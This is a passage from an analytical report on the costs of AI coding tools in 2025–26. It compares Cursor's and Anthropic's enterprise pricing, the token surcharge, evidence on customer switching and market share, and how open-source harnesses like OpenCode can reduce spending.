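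Cursor's dependence on its rivals' models made the cost of heavy use harder to absorb. The market research firm IDC (2026) pointed out that this dependence gives Anthropic and OpenAI influence over Cursor's costs. When a programmer's agent runs for an extra hour on Claude, Cursor has to pay Anthropic, which can sell the same hour below list price in its own product. Cursor estimated that a $200 Claude Code subscription could use up to $5,000 of computing a month, though The Decoder cautioned that outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models.

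More expensive models may have added to some bills. In Cursor's May 2026 price list, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 all cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but OpenAI's newer models cost more than its older ones. GPT-5 cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, while GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, so a company whose programmers switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would pay three to four times as much per token. Cursor resells rivals' models, which also explains why it passed the cost of heavier use on to customers and was so keen to move them to Composer. Sacra credits Composer and cheaper routing with bringing Cursor's gross margin above zero. But reselling doesn't explain why a company that stayed with Claude Sonnet should pay more for the same usage.

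The Next Web's less flattering explanation is that Cursor discounts where it wants to grow and "charges hard where customers are locked in". Chris Reed, Priceline's senior director of IT finance, similarly told Bellan that AI suppliers let companies try the product until they were hooked, and that his own company was now "kind of beholden to it". The consultancy's discount is the best evidence for this view, because a seller whose prices were set by its costs would struggle to take 83% off.

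Still, the discount shows how weak the lock-in was. The same models were available elsewhere, and Cursor lowered its price when the firm pushed back. If Cursor based its quotes on how much it thought each customer depended on it, it badly misjudged this one. Only one complete negotiation is on record, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the quote reflected a policy or was a salesperson's opening bid. The usage calculation is enough to explain a fivefold quote, so lock-in is more useful for explaining how far Cursor was prepared to lower its price.

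### Cursor's answer

Cursor presents the July 2026 change as good for customers. Its employee on the forum said the Standard seat had kept its price and gained usage, and that the effective cost would stay flat or fall for most teams. *AI Weekly*, citing other coverage, reported that Cursor said costs would fall for about 90% of teams. Cursor's announcement doesn't include that figure, and nobody has published the data behind it.

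The claim may well be true, but its baseline for the new plan is the previous Teams plan, which already charged for tokens. A company that signed an annual contract in the summer of 2025 never had that plan. It went straight from 500 requests to two pools of unknown size, and its finance department compared the new bill with the old request-based one.

The claim is also about the number of teams, not how much they spend. Cursor's figures show that a few heavy users account for much of the spending, so the remaining 10% could include many of the teams with the largest bills. Sanofi, whose chief digital officer was negotiating, was probably never going to pay the Teams list price.

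## Did companies leave Cursor for Claude Code?

Many companies moved programming work from Cursor to Claude Code in the winter of 2025–26, but it is harder to find companies that stopped paying Cursor. Cursor can count the IT consulting firm in the July story as a customer that renewed and spent more. But if the firm's expected Anthropic bill of at least $10 million, reported by The Next Web, is all for programming, Cursor now gets about 2% of what the firm spends with the two companies, down from nearly all of it.

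Sanofi's chief digital officer said only that he might not renew its Cursor contract. On The Information's video show, Bratton said a lot of companies had told her they were switching from Cursor to Claude Code or already had. She didn't say how many had cancelled their Cursor contracts.

### The move began before the July renewals

Other accounts agree with The Information that the mass move to Claude Code happened that winter, including 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of Cursor on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 5 January, Truell called a staff meeting that employees described as urgent and told them Cursor had to build its own models. By February, Claude Code's annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's revenue times twelve) had reached $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Developers were announcing on social media that they had cancelled Cursor.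 Dataconomy reproduced a 27 February post saying that an entire engineering team at the mortgage company Valon had just cancelled.

The price quotes that angered Sanofi and Druva came months later, so they can't have caused this. Price may still have played a part, since Cursor had already begun billing individuals and some companies by usage. Techzine's *Jaaromzet AI-codeerhulp Cursor bereikt 2 miljard dollar*, a Dutch article from early March that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says some small startups and independent developers had moved to Claude Code, which had a reputation for better prices.

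But the timing also matches the release of better models in November 2025. Bratton added that engineers preferred Claude Code, and that it was the first tool of its kind at many companies. Those companies had no Cursor contract to leave, so Claude Code's growth is a poor measure of Cursor's losses.

### What happened at Weave's customers

Among the roughly 200 Claude Code customers in Weave's data, half of them startups, Claude Code's cost per user rose substantially, and usage rose too. Cursor's median cost per user also rose, but its usage fell by 17%. Bratton saw this as a sign that Anthropic has more pricing power than Cursor.

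The choice of companies favours Claude Code, because a sample of Claude Code customers would exclude companies that never left Cursor and companies that tried Claude Code but went back. However, Weave sells routing, so it has no obvious reason to make Cursor in particular look bad.

Cost per user is also an unreliable measure, because it can rise without any change in price. Suppose six programmers at a company use Cursor and cost $10, $20, $40, $60, $100 and $300 a month. The median is $50. If the lightest user switches to Claude Code, Cursor loses 17% of its users at the company and the median rises to $60, although nobody is paying more. Cursor's revenue from the company falls by only 2%. Bratton didn't say whether Weave's 17% refers to people or activity, so this may not be what happened, but light users leaving could produce the same figures as easily as users leaving over a price increase.

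Claude Code bills rose faster than Cursor bills, so programmers who only wanted to avoid the steeper increase would have left Claude Code. Part of the rise in Claude Code bills must come from people using it more, which also suggests that they prefer it.

### What individual subscribers' receipts show

The best evidence on people who cancelled comes from YipitData's *Cursor Cancelers’ Direct Claude Subscription Rate Rose 11.3 Points*. YipitData, a market research company, tracks email receipts from a panel of people in the United States. It compared 324 established panel members who received a cancellation email from Cursor between July 2025 and January 2026 with 1,125 paying Cursor users who showed no sign of cancelling. It measured how many people in each group had a direct Anthropic subscription in spring 2025 and again a year later.

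| | March–May 2025 | March–May 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Cursor (324 people) | 19.4% | 54.3% | 34.9 points |
| Kept Cursor (1,125 people) | 26.0% | 49.6% | 23.6 points |
| Difference between the rises | | | 11.3 points |

Claude use was growing quickly among everyone, so the 34.9-point rise alone is weak evidence of an effect from cancelling Cursor. Subtracting the rise among people who kept Cursor removes that general growth, assuming both groups would otherwise have taken up Claude at the same pace. That leaves 11.3 points, or about 37 of the 324 people. A rough calculation that treats the two springs as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the difference is probably real but could be quite small.

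YipitData also tracked people's other subscriptions before and after they cancelled Cursor. About 15% had a Claude subscription three months before cancelling, about 30% in the month they cancelled and 39% six months later. Many seem to have tried Claude alongside Cursor and then dropped Cursor, which is consistent with replacing it. Over the same period, the share with subscriptions to other rival developer tools fell from about 20% to 12%, and the share with direct OpenAI subscriptions stayed near 4%.

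None of this proves that Claude replaced Cursor. A receipt from Anthropic shows that someone pays for Claude, but not whether they write code with it. Nearly half of the people who kept Cursor also had a Claude subscription, and YipitData found none for nearly half of those who cancelled. Its view of people's inboxes is incomplete, though, and some of the people it counts as keeping Cursor may have let their subscriptions lapse without an email.

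The panel is even less useful for measuring the effect of price. Cursor changed its individual plans in June 2025, just before the period in which YipitData looked for cancellations. People who stayed faced the same change as people who left, so comparing them can't show how many would have left if prices had stayed the same. Claude Code was also growing quickly at the time. Okta, which manages employees' logins to business software, dates Claude Code's explosive growth to spring 2025.

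The panel shows almost nothing about large companies, because programmers don't get individual receipts when their employer buys, say, 800 licences. A programmer whose employer starts paying for Cursor may also cancel a personal subscription, and YipitData would then count a new corporate user as a loss. All the cancellations happened at least five months before the July reports.

### Cursor's revenue kept growing

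Cursor's revenue grew very fast, whereas it should have suffered if companies had been leaving in large numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that annualised revenue reached $100 million in January 2025 and passed $2 billion in February 2026. According to Techzine, revenue had doubled in the three months to February, when companies were supposedly moving to Claude Code en masse.

In June, Forbes reported that Cursor's revenue was about $4 billion, according to a profile of Cursor by Amplifying, a research site that tracks coding agents. Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal* gives revenue from business customers only, based on company data that Reuters had seen.

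| Date | Annualised revenue | From business customers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | – |
| February 2026 | over $2 billion | about 60%, or $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | about $4 billion | about $2.6 billion |

These figures come from different people and may not cover exactly the same dates. 鲍 puts total revenue at only $2.7 billion in June, which would leave almost nothing from individuals if the business figure is right, so the $2.7 billion is probably a few months old. If the table's figures are right, revenue from individuals also grew, from about $800 million to $1.4 billion, even though individuals were the customers most visibly leaving.

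A source told Bratton that Cursor's enterprise revenue had grown about sevenfold between the start of 2026 and late July. That is hard to reconcile with the table if "enterprise" means every business customer. Dividing June's $2.6 billion by seven gives about $370 million for the start of the year, and business revenue would then have had to triple by February. The source was more likely counting only large companies, where Cursor's revenue started from a lower base. Either way, Cursor was selling far more to companies in July than in January.

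But revenue growth doesn't show that customers were staying. Under usage-based billing, a company that loses a sixth of its Cursor users can still pay Cursor more if the remaining users run more agents. Renewals at higher prices also add to revenue. If Druva paid anything close to five times its old price, its renewal would count as strong growth however annoyed it was. The same source said use of Composer and Grok inside Cursor had grown elevenfold in 2026. That is better evidence of interest in the product, since customers who wanted only Claude or GPT could have bought them directly.

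### Paying for both

Many companies, like T-Mobile, give their programmers more than one tool. A finance company with about 2,000 employees told The Pragmatic Engineer that Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop app each had roughly 800 to 1,200 users there. Claude Code and Cursor together accounted for most of the AI budget that Uber used up so quickly, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*.

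Individuals also pay for both. Between September 2025 and February 2026, 37.4% of the Cursor subscribers in YipitData's panel also paid Anthropic directly, while only 5.1% of Anthropic's subscribers also paid Cursor. Both percentages count the same people, those who paid both companies, so Anthropic must have had about seven times as many paying subscribers in the panel as Cursor. Claude could therefore grow a great deal with only a small part of that growth coming from Cursor.

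Ramp (2026), which issues company payment cards and can see what its customers buy, concluded that most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses adding a second supplier rather than leaving OpenAI. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Both companies lost about 4% of their business customers a month, whereas OpenAI should have been losing customers faster if businesses were leaving it for Anthropic.

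The test has a limitation that matters for Cursor. It doesn't count a business as lost if it keeps a small contract and moves all its heavy work elsewhere, as the consulting firm seems to have done. Still, at the 4% rate, a supplier would lose about 39% of its starting customers in a year, and both companies were growing. A steady stream of cancellation stories is normal in this market and doesn't mean a product is failing.

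By May there were signs that more companies were actually switching. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, though it didn't report switching from Cursor separately. Of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI, 52% used both.

The individual stories are consistent with the growth figures. Some individuals and small startups cancelled Cursor, while larger companies mostly kept it and added Claude Code. Spending on AI coding tools per programmer was rising so fast that Cursor could earn more from a company while getting a much smaller share of its budget. For example, a company that used to spend $20 a month on a programmer's tools, all of it on Cursor, might now spend $200, with $50 going to Cursor. Cursor's revenue from that programmer would have more than doubled, even though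 she had moved most of her work to Claude Code.

### Market share up to December 2026

Total spending also grew faster on Claude Code and Codex than on tools from independent companies, a group that includes Cursor. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, summarises a November report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies and combined their answers with its own market analysis. Menlo estimated that companies spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times as much as the year before. Of this, $24 billion went to Claude Code and Codex, up from about $1 billion. Spending on the independent companies, which also include Cognition, Factory and app builders such as Lovable, grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion.

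The independents' 2025 sales work out to about $3.5 billion of a $4.4 billion market, or nearly 80%. Their share fell to about 30% in 2026, even though their sales almost tripled, because nearly four-fifths of the market's growth went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so these numbers serve its interests. Its figures for Claude Code, Codex and the independents add up to the full $34 billion, which leaves nothing for Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Menlo may count Copilot elsewhere, in which case all of these shares are too high. Menlo may also credit some revenue to the wrong company, because Cursor pays part of what it earns to Anthropic and OpenAI for their models.

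Codex appears to have gained more usage share than Claude Code in the first half of the year. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) draws on the security company's monitoring of devices at its corporate customers. Among developers who used a coding assistant, Codex's share rose by 16 percentage points between January and June and Claude Code's rose by 6, while Cursor's fell by 11.

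Cyberhaven points out that a tool can lose share as the number of people using coding assistants grows. But that growth was too small to explain Cursor's loss. Even if Cursor had started with half of all usage, total usage would have had to grow by 28% for Cursor's usage to stay level, and the proportion of developers using any assistant rose by only about 12%.

People using a second tool could explain it better. Suppose ten developers use one assistant each, and four of them use Cursor. Then four of the ten add Codex, and nobody stops using Cursor. If each tool a developer uses is counted separately, there are now 14 uses, and Cursor's share has fallen from 40% to 29%. Adding Codex is easy because it comes with ChatGPT plans at little or no extra cost. Cyberhaven doesn't explain how it counts people who use two tools, and it's impossible to tell from its figures whether developers abandoned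 Cursor or just added another tool.

Codex's new users may also have used it lightly. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers started Claude Code 6.45 times a day per machine and Codex 2.15 times. Those companies were heavy Claude Code customers by definition, so the gap is probably smaller elsewhere.

Retention would be the most direct evidence of whether companies left, but the later data are poor. Ramp reported in September that 95% of businesses with a supplier in its "AI Coding Tools" category used Cursor, down one point in a year. That is weak evidence of loyalty, because a category where 95% of buyers use Cursor can hardly include Claude Code and Codex. A business that dropped Cursor and kept only Claude Code would probably disappear from the category, and the percentage would barely move. A renewal rate for large customers whose contracts ended in the summer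 of 2026 would be far more informative, but Cursor hasn't published one.

The most recent figures come from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to 1 December, Claude Code accounts for 83% of 225.8 million public changes that carry a coding agent's name. Cursor is in the top three. This count exaggerates Claude Code's lead, because changes made in Cursor's editor appear under the programmers' own names, and Cursor began labelling its agents' work only in early 2026. The count also excludes private company code. In the week to 25 October, programmers published about 376,000 changes signed by Cursor, 1.8% fewer than the week before, so there was no sudden exodus that autumn, at least in public code.

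## Is Claude Code cheaper than Cursor for a company?

Claude Code is cheaper at published prices if both tools do the same work on the same Claude model with the same number of tokens. Anthropic charges companies its list price. Cursor buys the tokens from Anthropic and charges business customers the list price plus $0.25 per million tokens. On an average agent task, the extra charge is more than half the cost of the model.

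A company that moves to Claude Code can still see its total bill rise steeply. Anthropic now charges large customers for every token, and some of them have used far more tokens than they budgeted for.

### Cursor's surcharge

Cursor calls the extra charge the Cursor Token Rate and applies it to input, output and cached tokens. The average task in the April 2026 study used 4.17 million tokens and cost $1.86. If a company ran that task through Cursor, the surcharge would add $1.04 (4.17 million tokens at $0.25 per million), for a total of $2.90, or 56% more.

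The surcharge matters so much because most of an agent's tokens are cached, and cached tokens are very cheap. With Claude Sonnet 4's list prices, it works out like this:

| Type of token | List price per million | Price with surcharge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $15.00 | $15.25 | 2% |
| New input | $3.00 | $3.25 | 8% |
| Cached input | $0.30 | $0.55 | 83% |

The surcharge doubles the price of rereading cached text on Claude Fable 5.1, which is otherwise $0.25 per million tokens. If model makers keep cutting their cache prices, a fixed surcharge will make up a growing share of the bill.

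Two harnesses rarely use the same number of tokens, though. Cursor would match Claude Code's cost if it did the same job with about 36% fewer tokens. That might happen on some projects, because the surcharge helps pay for a searchable index of the customer's code, and an agent with a good index may open fewer irrelevant files. A company would have to run the same tasks in both tools to find out which is cheaper for its work.

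Companies on the Teams plan began paying the surcharge at their first renewal after 15 September 2025, when they also moved to per-token billing. Truell said it covered indexing and the cost of running tools with Cursor's own models. According to Cursor, the only way to avoid it in May 2026 was to use Auto. By October, Cursor had also exempted its own models and 15 models from other companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The exemption covers models whose cached tokens cost less than $0.10 per million.

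A complaint on Cursor's forum, *Token Fee on Teams Plan makes it unusable for development*, shows why cheap models needed an exemption from the token surcharge. The customer had used 37.8 million tokens of GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, nearly all of them cached. The model cost about $1.45 and the surcharge $9.45. Cursor has since exempted that model, but not Claude Sonnet or Claude Opus, so a company that wants Anthropic's stronger models still pays the surcharge.

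A company that uses its own Anthropic API key pays Anthropic for the tokens and still pays Cursor the surcharge of $0.25 per million tokens. Individual subscribers don't pay the surcharge, which may be one reason the five-person team in the earlier forum discussion went back to individual plans.

Large companies on negotiated Enterprise contracts also pay the markup on model prices, according to Cursor's October rules. They may be able to negotiate a lower one, since the daily.dev guide lists the markup among the negotiable terms and Cursor invites larger teams to ask about volume discounts. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how many customers pay the full rate.

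### What a month of work costs

Anthropic's Enterprise seat has a list price of $20 a month, according to Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter*. Cursor's cheapest paid seat for new teams costs $30. Neither price includes any use of Claude models. Suppose a programmer gives an agent 40 tasks a month, each the size of the average task in the study, and runs all of them on Claude:

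| | Claude Enterprise | Cursor Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | $20 | $30 |
| 40 tasks at list price | $74 | $74 |
| Surcharge | – | $42 |
| Total per month | $94 | $146 |

Cursor costs 55% more in this example, but its seat includes a weekly allowance for Cursor's own models, Composer and Grok. Claude's seat has nothing comparable. If the programmer ran 18 of the 40 tasks on those models and stayed within the allowance, the two bills would be about equal. If she moved more than 18, Cursor would be cheaper, provided the results were good enough. A company that wants only Claude therefore has a good reason to buy it from Anthropic, while one that is happy with Composer for routine work may not.

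The smallest customers can get a much better deal from Anthropic than large companies can. The Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, or 50 if bought through a salesperson, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Individuals and smaller companies can buy plans that still include some usage in a fixed price. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calls his $100-a-month plans from Anthropic and OpenAI "a fantastic deal" for heavy users of coding agents. Cursor's estimate that a $200 subscription could use up to $5,000 of computing, even if correct, applies to this kind of plan and not to a large company that pays for each token.

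### Anthropic also stopped charging large companies a flat price

Anthropic used to sell large companies two kinds of seat, at $40 and $200 per user per month, each with a usage allowance. These companies could also get 10–15% off tokens bought separately, according to Forrester. In April 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic was replacing these plans with usage-based billing, a change some customers had begun to notice in the preceding weeks.

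The new seats cost $20 for technical staff and $10 for everyone else, and covered only access to the products. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that customers also had to commit to monthly spending based on Anthropic's estimate of their token use. Forrester advises customers to challenge that estimate before signing, because it now matters more than the seat price.

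Fredrik Filipsson, whose company helps businesses negotiate software licences, estimated that the change would double or triple costs for heavy users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*. A $20 seat plus usage costs more than the old $200 seat once usage passes $180 a month, or about 97 average tasks. At Jellyfish's median usage of $81, the company would pay $101 per user, about half the old price. At the mean of $248, it would pay $268, or 34% more.

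A user at twice that mean would cost $516, about two and a half times the old price, consistent with Filipsson's estimate. But the old seat's allowance was limited, so very heavy users may already have been paying for extra tokens.

Losing the discount on separately bought tokens is a direct price increase. A customer who used to get 10–15% off would pay 11–18% more for the same tokens. The rest of the change mostly charges customers for usage that the flat price used to cover, as Cursor's change did.

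Anthropic's new terms are very close to the ones Cursor introduced for Teams in September 2025. For a programmer who used more than the included $20, the earlier formula for a Cursor seat simplifies to 20 + *u*, so the company would have paid the same for her on either plan, apart from the surcharge.

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had merged its seats into a single type. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* gives these terms:

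- The customer pays for seats a year at a time, and Anthropic charges separately for every token at the list price.
- Companies that require Anthropic to process their data only in the United States pay 10% more for recent models.
- Administrators can set spending limits for the whole company and for each user. Work stops when someone reaches a limit, and a dashboard counts the days that staff have lost this way.
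- Customers on older plans move to the new terms at their next renewal.

The delay until renewal may help explain why Claude Code looked cheap in July. A company with an older Anthropic contract could have been comparing Cursor's new prices with Anthropic's old ones. Sanofi's chief digital officer, who told The Information that he got a better deal with Claude Code, may have been in that position, but The Next Web's summary doesn't describe his contract.

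Many of Anthropic's large customers planned to absorb the higher costs, according to a passage from The Information quoted in jasonp's *One Way Street*. Forrester's clients, however, complained that the new terms took away much of what had made Claude Code attractive.

Negotiation makes Anthropic's real prices uncertain too. Forrester says the new plan has no discounts on tokens, but in September The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that both companies gave customers discounts. Anthropic was strict with customers once they had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. In November, Palazzolo's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* described many large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model makers. The comparison at list prices may therefore not hold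 for a buyer with a good offer from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Why Uber ran out of money

Uber gave Claude Code to its engineers in December 2025 and had spent its 2026 AI budget by April. According to IT Masters Mag's *El caso Uber* (2026), the most detailed account of the overspending, finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy said the company had set the budget in November, before new models arrived in December, and had underestimated the effect of AI tools. The share of engineers using coding agents rose from 32% in February to 84% in March. Uber also ranked its engineers by how much they used Claude Code, which encouraged them to use more tokens whether or not they needed to.

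Based on these figures, heavier use was probably the main cause. The share of engineers using agents grew more than 2.5-fold in a month, which would have raised the bill sharply even at unchanged prices. Uber's contract isn't public, so a change in its terms could also have contributed.

The sums were also modest for a company of Uber's size, even though Uber had forecast them poorly. IT Masters Mag puts the average cost at $150 to $250 per engineer per month, with heavy users at $500 to $2,000. For about 5,000 engineers, the average comes to $9 million to $15 million a year, less than half a percent of the $3.4 billion that Uber spent on research and development in 2025.

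Uber then brought its spending under control without cutting back on agents. In August its engineer Uday Kiran Medisetty wrote on Uber's blog that weekly users had grown sevenfold and requests 9.4-fold since February, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen almost 34% from its peak, and the cost of a session 52%.

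Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, lists several of the changes:

- Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models.
- It limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even on models that can handle a million.
- It showed engineers the running cost of each session.
- It kept text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often paused for longer than five minutes.

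Uber also stopped loading the descriptions of some tools into every session. These measures all reduce either the number of tokens or the price per token in the earlier formula, and most would work in any harness that allowed them.

The 34% saving would keep Uber's spending level only until requests had grown by about half, so it can't account for all of Uber's success if requests kept growing quickly. Keeping spending level beyond that point would have required other savings, such as cheaper models. Uber doesn't say how much of the 9.4-fold growth came after April, and its spending still rose overall between February and August.

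### The consultancy's $10 million

The Next Web reported that an IT consulting firm expects an Anthropic bill of at least $10 million. That is 50 times what the firm paid Cursor the year before. Price alone can't explain an increase that large, so the firm must be using far more AI.

$10 million spread over the firm's 800 Cursor licences is about $1,040 per person per month, four times the mean in Jellyfish's data. The firm's programmers may be unusually heavy users, or many more than 800 people may use Claude, some of them for work other than programming.

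Buying directly may still have saved the firm money. If it had bought $10 million of Claude through Cursor and used tokens in the same proportions as the average task, the surcharge would have added $5.6 million, though the firm would surely have negotiated, as it did over the renewal. But it rejected a $1.5 million quote from one supplier and then expected to spend more than six times that with another, so keeping its AI spending down can't have been its only aim.

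Bills like this are unusual. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, cites Ramp data showing that the median customer spent $136 per employee per year on AI, while customers at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000. Most companies would not notice the difference between Cursor's price and Anthropic's.

### Microsoft had its own product to promote

In mid-May 2026 Microsoft began cancelling most of the Claude Code licences in its Experiences and Devices division, which covers Windows and Microsoft 365. It told engineers there to switch to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own coding agent, by 30 June, PYMNTS reported. Microsoft had opened Claude Code to thousands of employees six months earlier.

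*Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) treats the decision as a sign that AI costs too much. Cost probably mattered, because 30 June was the last day of Microsoft's financial year, and unnamed sources called year-end savings a major reason. Microsoft's official reason was to settle on one tool, according to The Decoder.

Microsoft sells Copilot, so it had reasons to switch its engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI even if Claude Code had been cheap. The engineers preferred Claude Code, which had some features that Copilot CLI lacked. Moving thousands of them to Copilot gave the GitHub team a strong incentive to catch up, and Microsoft stopped paying a competitor for something it makes itself. Few other companies can switch to a coding tool of their own, so Microsoft's example is little help in deciding whether they should choose Claude Code or Cursor.

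### Using a Claude subscription in another harness

The price of using Claude directly through Anthropic depends on the harness as well as the model. Until April 2026, Claude subscribers could use their allowance in some third-party harnesses, including OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents that work on their own for long periods. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions and said the same rule would soon apply to all third-party harnesses. Subscribers who wanted to keep using one had to pay for the extra usage or use an API key, which lets other software buy tokens directly from Anthropic at the list price.

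Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He said Anthropic had limited computing capacity and was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. The Indian Express (2026) also reported the reply from OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who by then worked for OpenAI. Steinberger said Anthropic had copied popular features into its closed harness and then locked out open source. He and a colleague had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change but only delayed it by a week.

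Cherny's argument makes economic sense. A flat price works only if most subscribers use much less than their limit, and an agent that runs all day is likely to reach it. A harness that uses the cache poorly also costs Anthropic more for the same work. Cherny said he had contributed code to OpenClaw to improve its caching, which suggests that poor caching was a problem there.

But Anthropic could have limited heavy use in every harness, including its own. A rule that depends on who made the harness also protects Claude Code from competition, as Steinberger complained. He had an interest in the matter too, and Anthropic could have had both reasons for the rule.

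To soften the change, Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and up to 30% off bundles of extra usage, according to News Ghana's *Anthropic Ends Free Third-Party Access for Claude Code Subscribers* (2026).

### The June plan that Anthropic paused

In May, Anthropic announced a broader change. From 15 June, three ways of using Claude without a person typing each instruction would draw on a separate monthly credit, at list price, instead of the subscription's allowance. These were the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents; `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code from a script; and an integration that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub. The change also covered other companies' apps built on the Agent SDK.

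The credit ranged from $20 to $200, depending on the plan. Tech Times' *Anthropic Ends Subscription Subsidy for Agents June 15* (2026) reports that companies on the usage-based Enterprise plan would get $20 per user, and users with a Standard seat on the older Enterprise plan would get nothing. Once the credit ran out, automated jobs would fail unless the customer had agreed to pay for more.

An Anthropic developer said customers would not pay extra. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* called this incomplete because people had been doing this work within a heavily subsidised allowance. At the study's average cost per task, a $20 monthly credit pays for fewer than 11 tasks.

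Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start, saying it wanted the plan to better fit how people used Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that Anthropic was also worried about possible price cuts at OpenAI and about losing customers shortly before going public. Both motives are plausible, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed them.

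### The rules in December 2026

The pause is still in force, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). The Agent SDK and `claude -p` draw on the plan's normal limits when subscribers sign in with their plan.

The April rule also still seems to apply. In a July blog post, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, Junaid (2026) describes signing in to Pi, an open-source harness, with a Claude subscription. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill this use per token and not count it towards his plan. He also could not use his subscription in OpenCode.

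That looks inconsistent with Anthropic's June notice that "third-party app usage" still drew on subscription limits. Most likely, the notice was about apps built on Anthropic's own Agent SDK, while Pi and OpenCode run the model's steps with their own code. Anthropic adds to the confusion in its documentation by telling outside developers to use API keys and forbidding them to offer a Claude login in their products without its permission.

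Since 7 October, Anthropic has also given some subscribers a monthly credit for its API. The credit is worth $100 or $200 on individual Max plans and $20 or $100 per seat on Team plans, up to $500 for the whole team, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Enterprise customers don't get it. It should also work in an open-source harness that uses an API key from the linked account. At $1.86 a task, $500 pays for about 269 tasks a month, which a team of ten could use up in a week or two.

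| Anthropic plan | Price of Claude in Claude Code | Price of Claude in an open-source harness |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | List price | List price, through an API key |
| Team or Max | Fixed price, up to the plan's limits | List price, after the monthly credit |

A large company on the Enterprise plan therefore pays the same per token whether its programmers use Claude Code or OpenCode. Switching saves money only if the new harness uses fewer tokens or sends some of the work to cheaper models. A small company on a Team plan loses its subsidised usage when it runs Claude in another harness. Its bill could go up even if the new harness uses fewer tokens, unless it also moves much of the work to a cheaper model.

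## How can an open-source harness and a router lower the bill?

An open-source harness can save money in three ways. The company may stop paying a fee for the tool, use fewer tokens per task, and send part of the work to cheaper models. News reports tend to combine all three savings into one percentage. Cheaper models usually save the most, and a company can use them without leaving Cursor or Claude Code, because some routers work inside both.

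### What a harness decides at each step

OpenCode is one of the most widely used open-source harnesses. It had 13 million monthly users in June 2026, a year after its release, according to Huxiu's *OpenCode在Claude Code等巨头夹缝中崛起* (2026). Its documentation shows where a harness can save or waste tokens.

The harness decides how much text to send to the model. OpenCode limits the length of tool results because the company pays for them again at every later step. According to OpenCode's *Tools*, reading a file returns at most 2,000 lines or 50 KiB at a time, and a text search returns 100 matching lines by default. If a command prints a lot of output, OpenCode sends the model a shortened version and saves the rest in a file. In the postage example, the model could search for "postage" and read only the 80 lines around the match.

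The harness also chooses which tools to offer and must describe them to the model in every request. OpenCode gives supported GPT models a single tool that can change several files at once, and gives other models separate tools for editing and writing. Many companies connect further tools, such as a bug tracker or a database. OpenCode normally leaves their full descriptions out of the request and lets the model call them from a short program, a feature called Code Mode. The program can combine several results and return only the answer. If a company turns Code Mode off, every request includes the full definition of every connected tool.

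Long jobs eventually fill the model's context, the maximum text it can take in at once. According to OpenCode's *Compaction*, when the limit is 200,000 tokens, OpenCode replaces the conversation with a summary at about 170,000 and keeps roughly the last 15,000 tokens word for word. The input for the earlier 100-step job cost $5.91 with caching. If OpenCode summarised it halfway and resumed from about 40,000 tokens, the total would be a little over $4. The summary leaves out detail, though, so the agent may have to reopen files it has already read.

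A job normally ends when the model answers without calling another tool. A stuck agent can keep calling tools for a long time, so OpenCode lets a company cap the number of steps. On the last step, OpenCode removes the tools and prompts the model for a text summary.

Finally, the harness controls which model is called. In OpenCode, a session keeps one model until the user picks another. But the main agent can hand work to a *subagent*, which runs in a separate conversation without the main agent's history and can have its own model. A company might use Claude Opus for the main agent and a cheap model for Explore, a built-in subagent that searches and reads code without editing it. According to OpenCode's *Agents*, a subagent uses the main agent's model unless someone assigns it another, so installing OpenCode doesn't by itself move any work to a cheaper model.

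### Kilo Code, Cline and Pi

Kilo Code has a router built in. Its command-line version is a modified copy of OpenCode, so the two have much in common.

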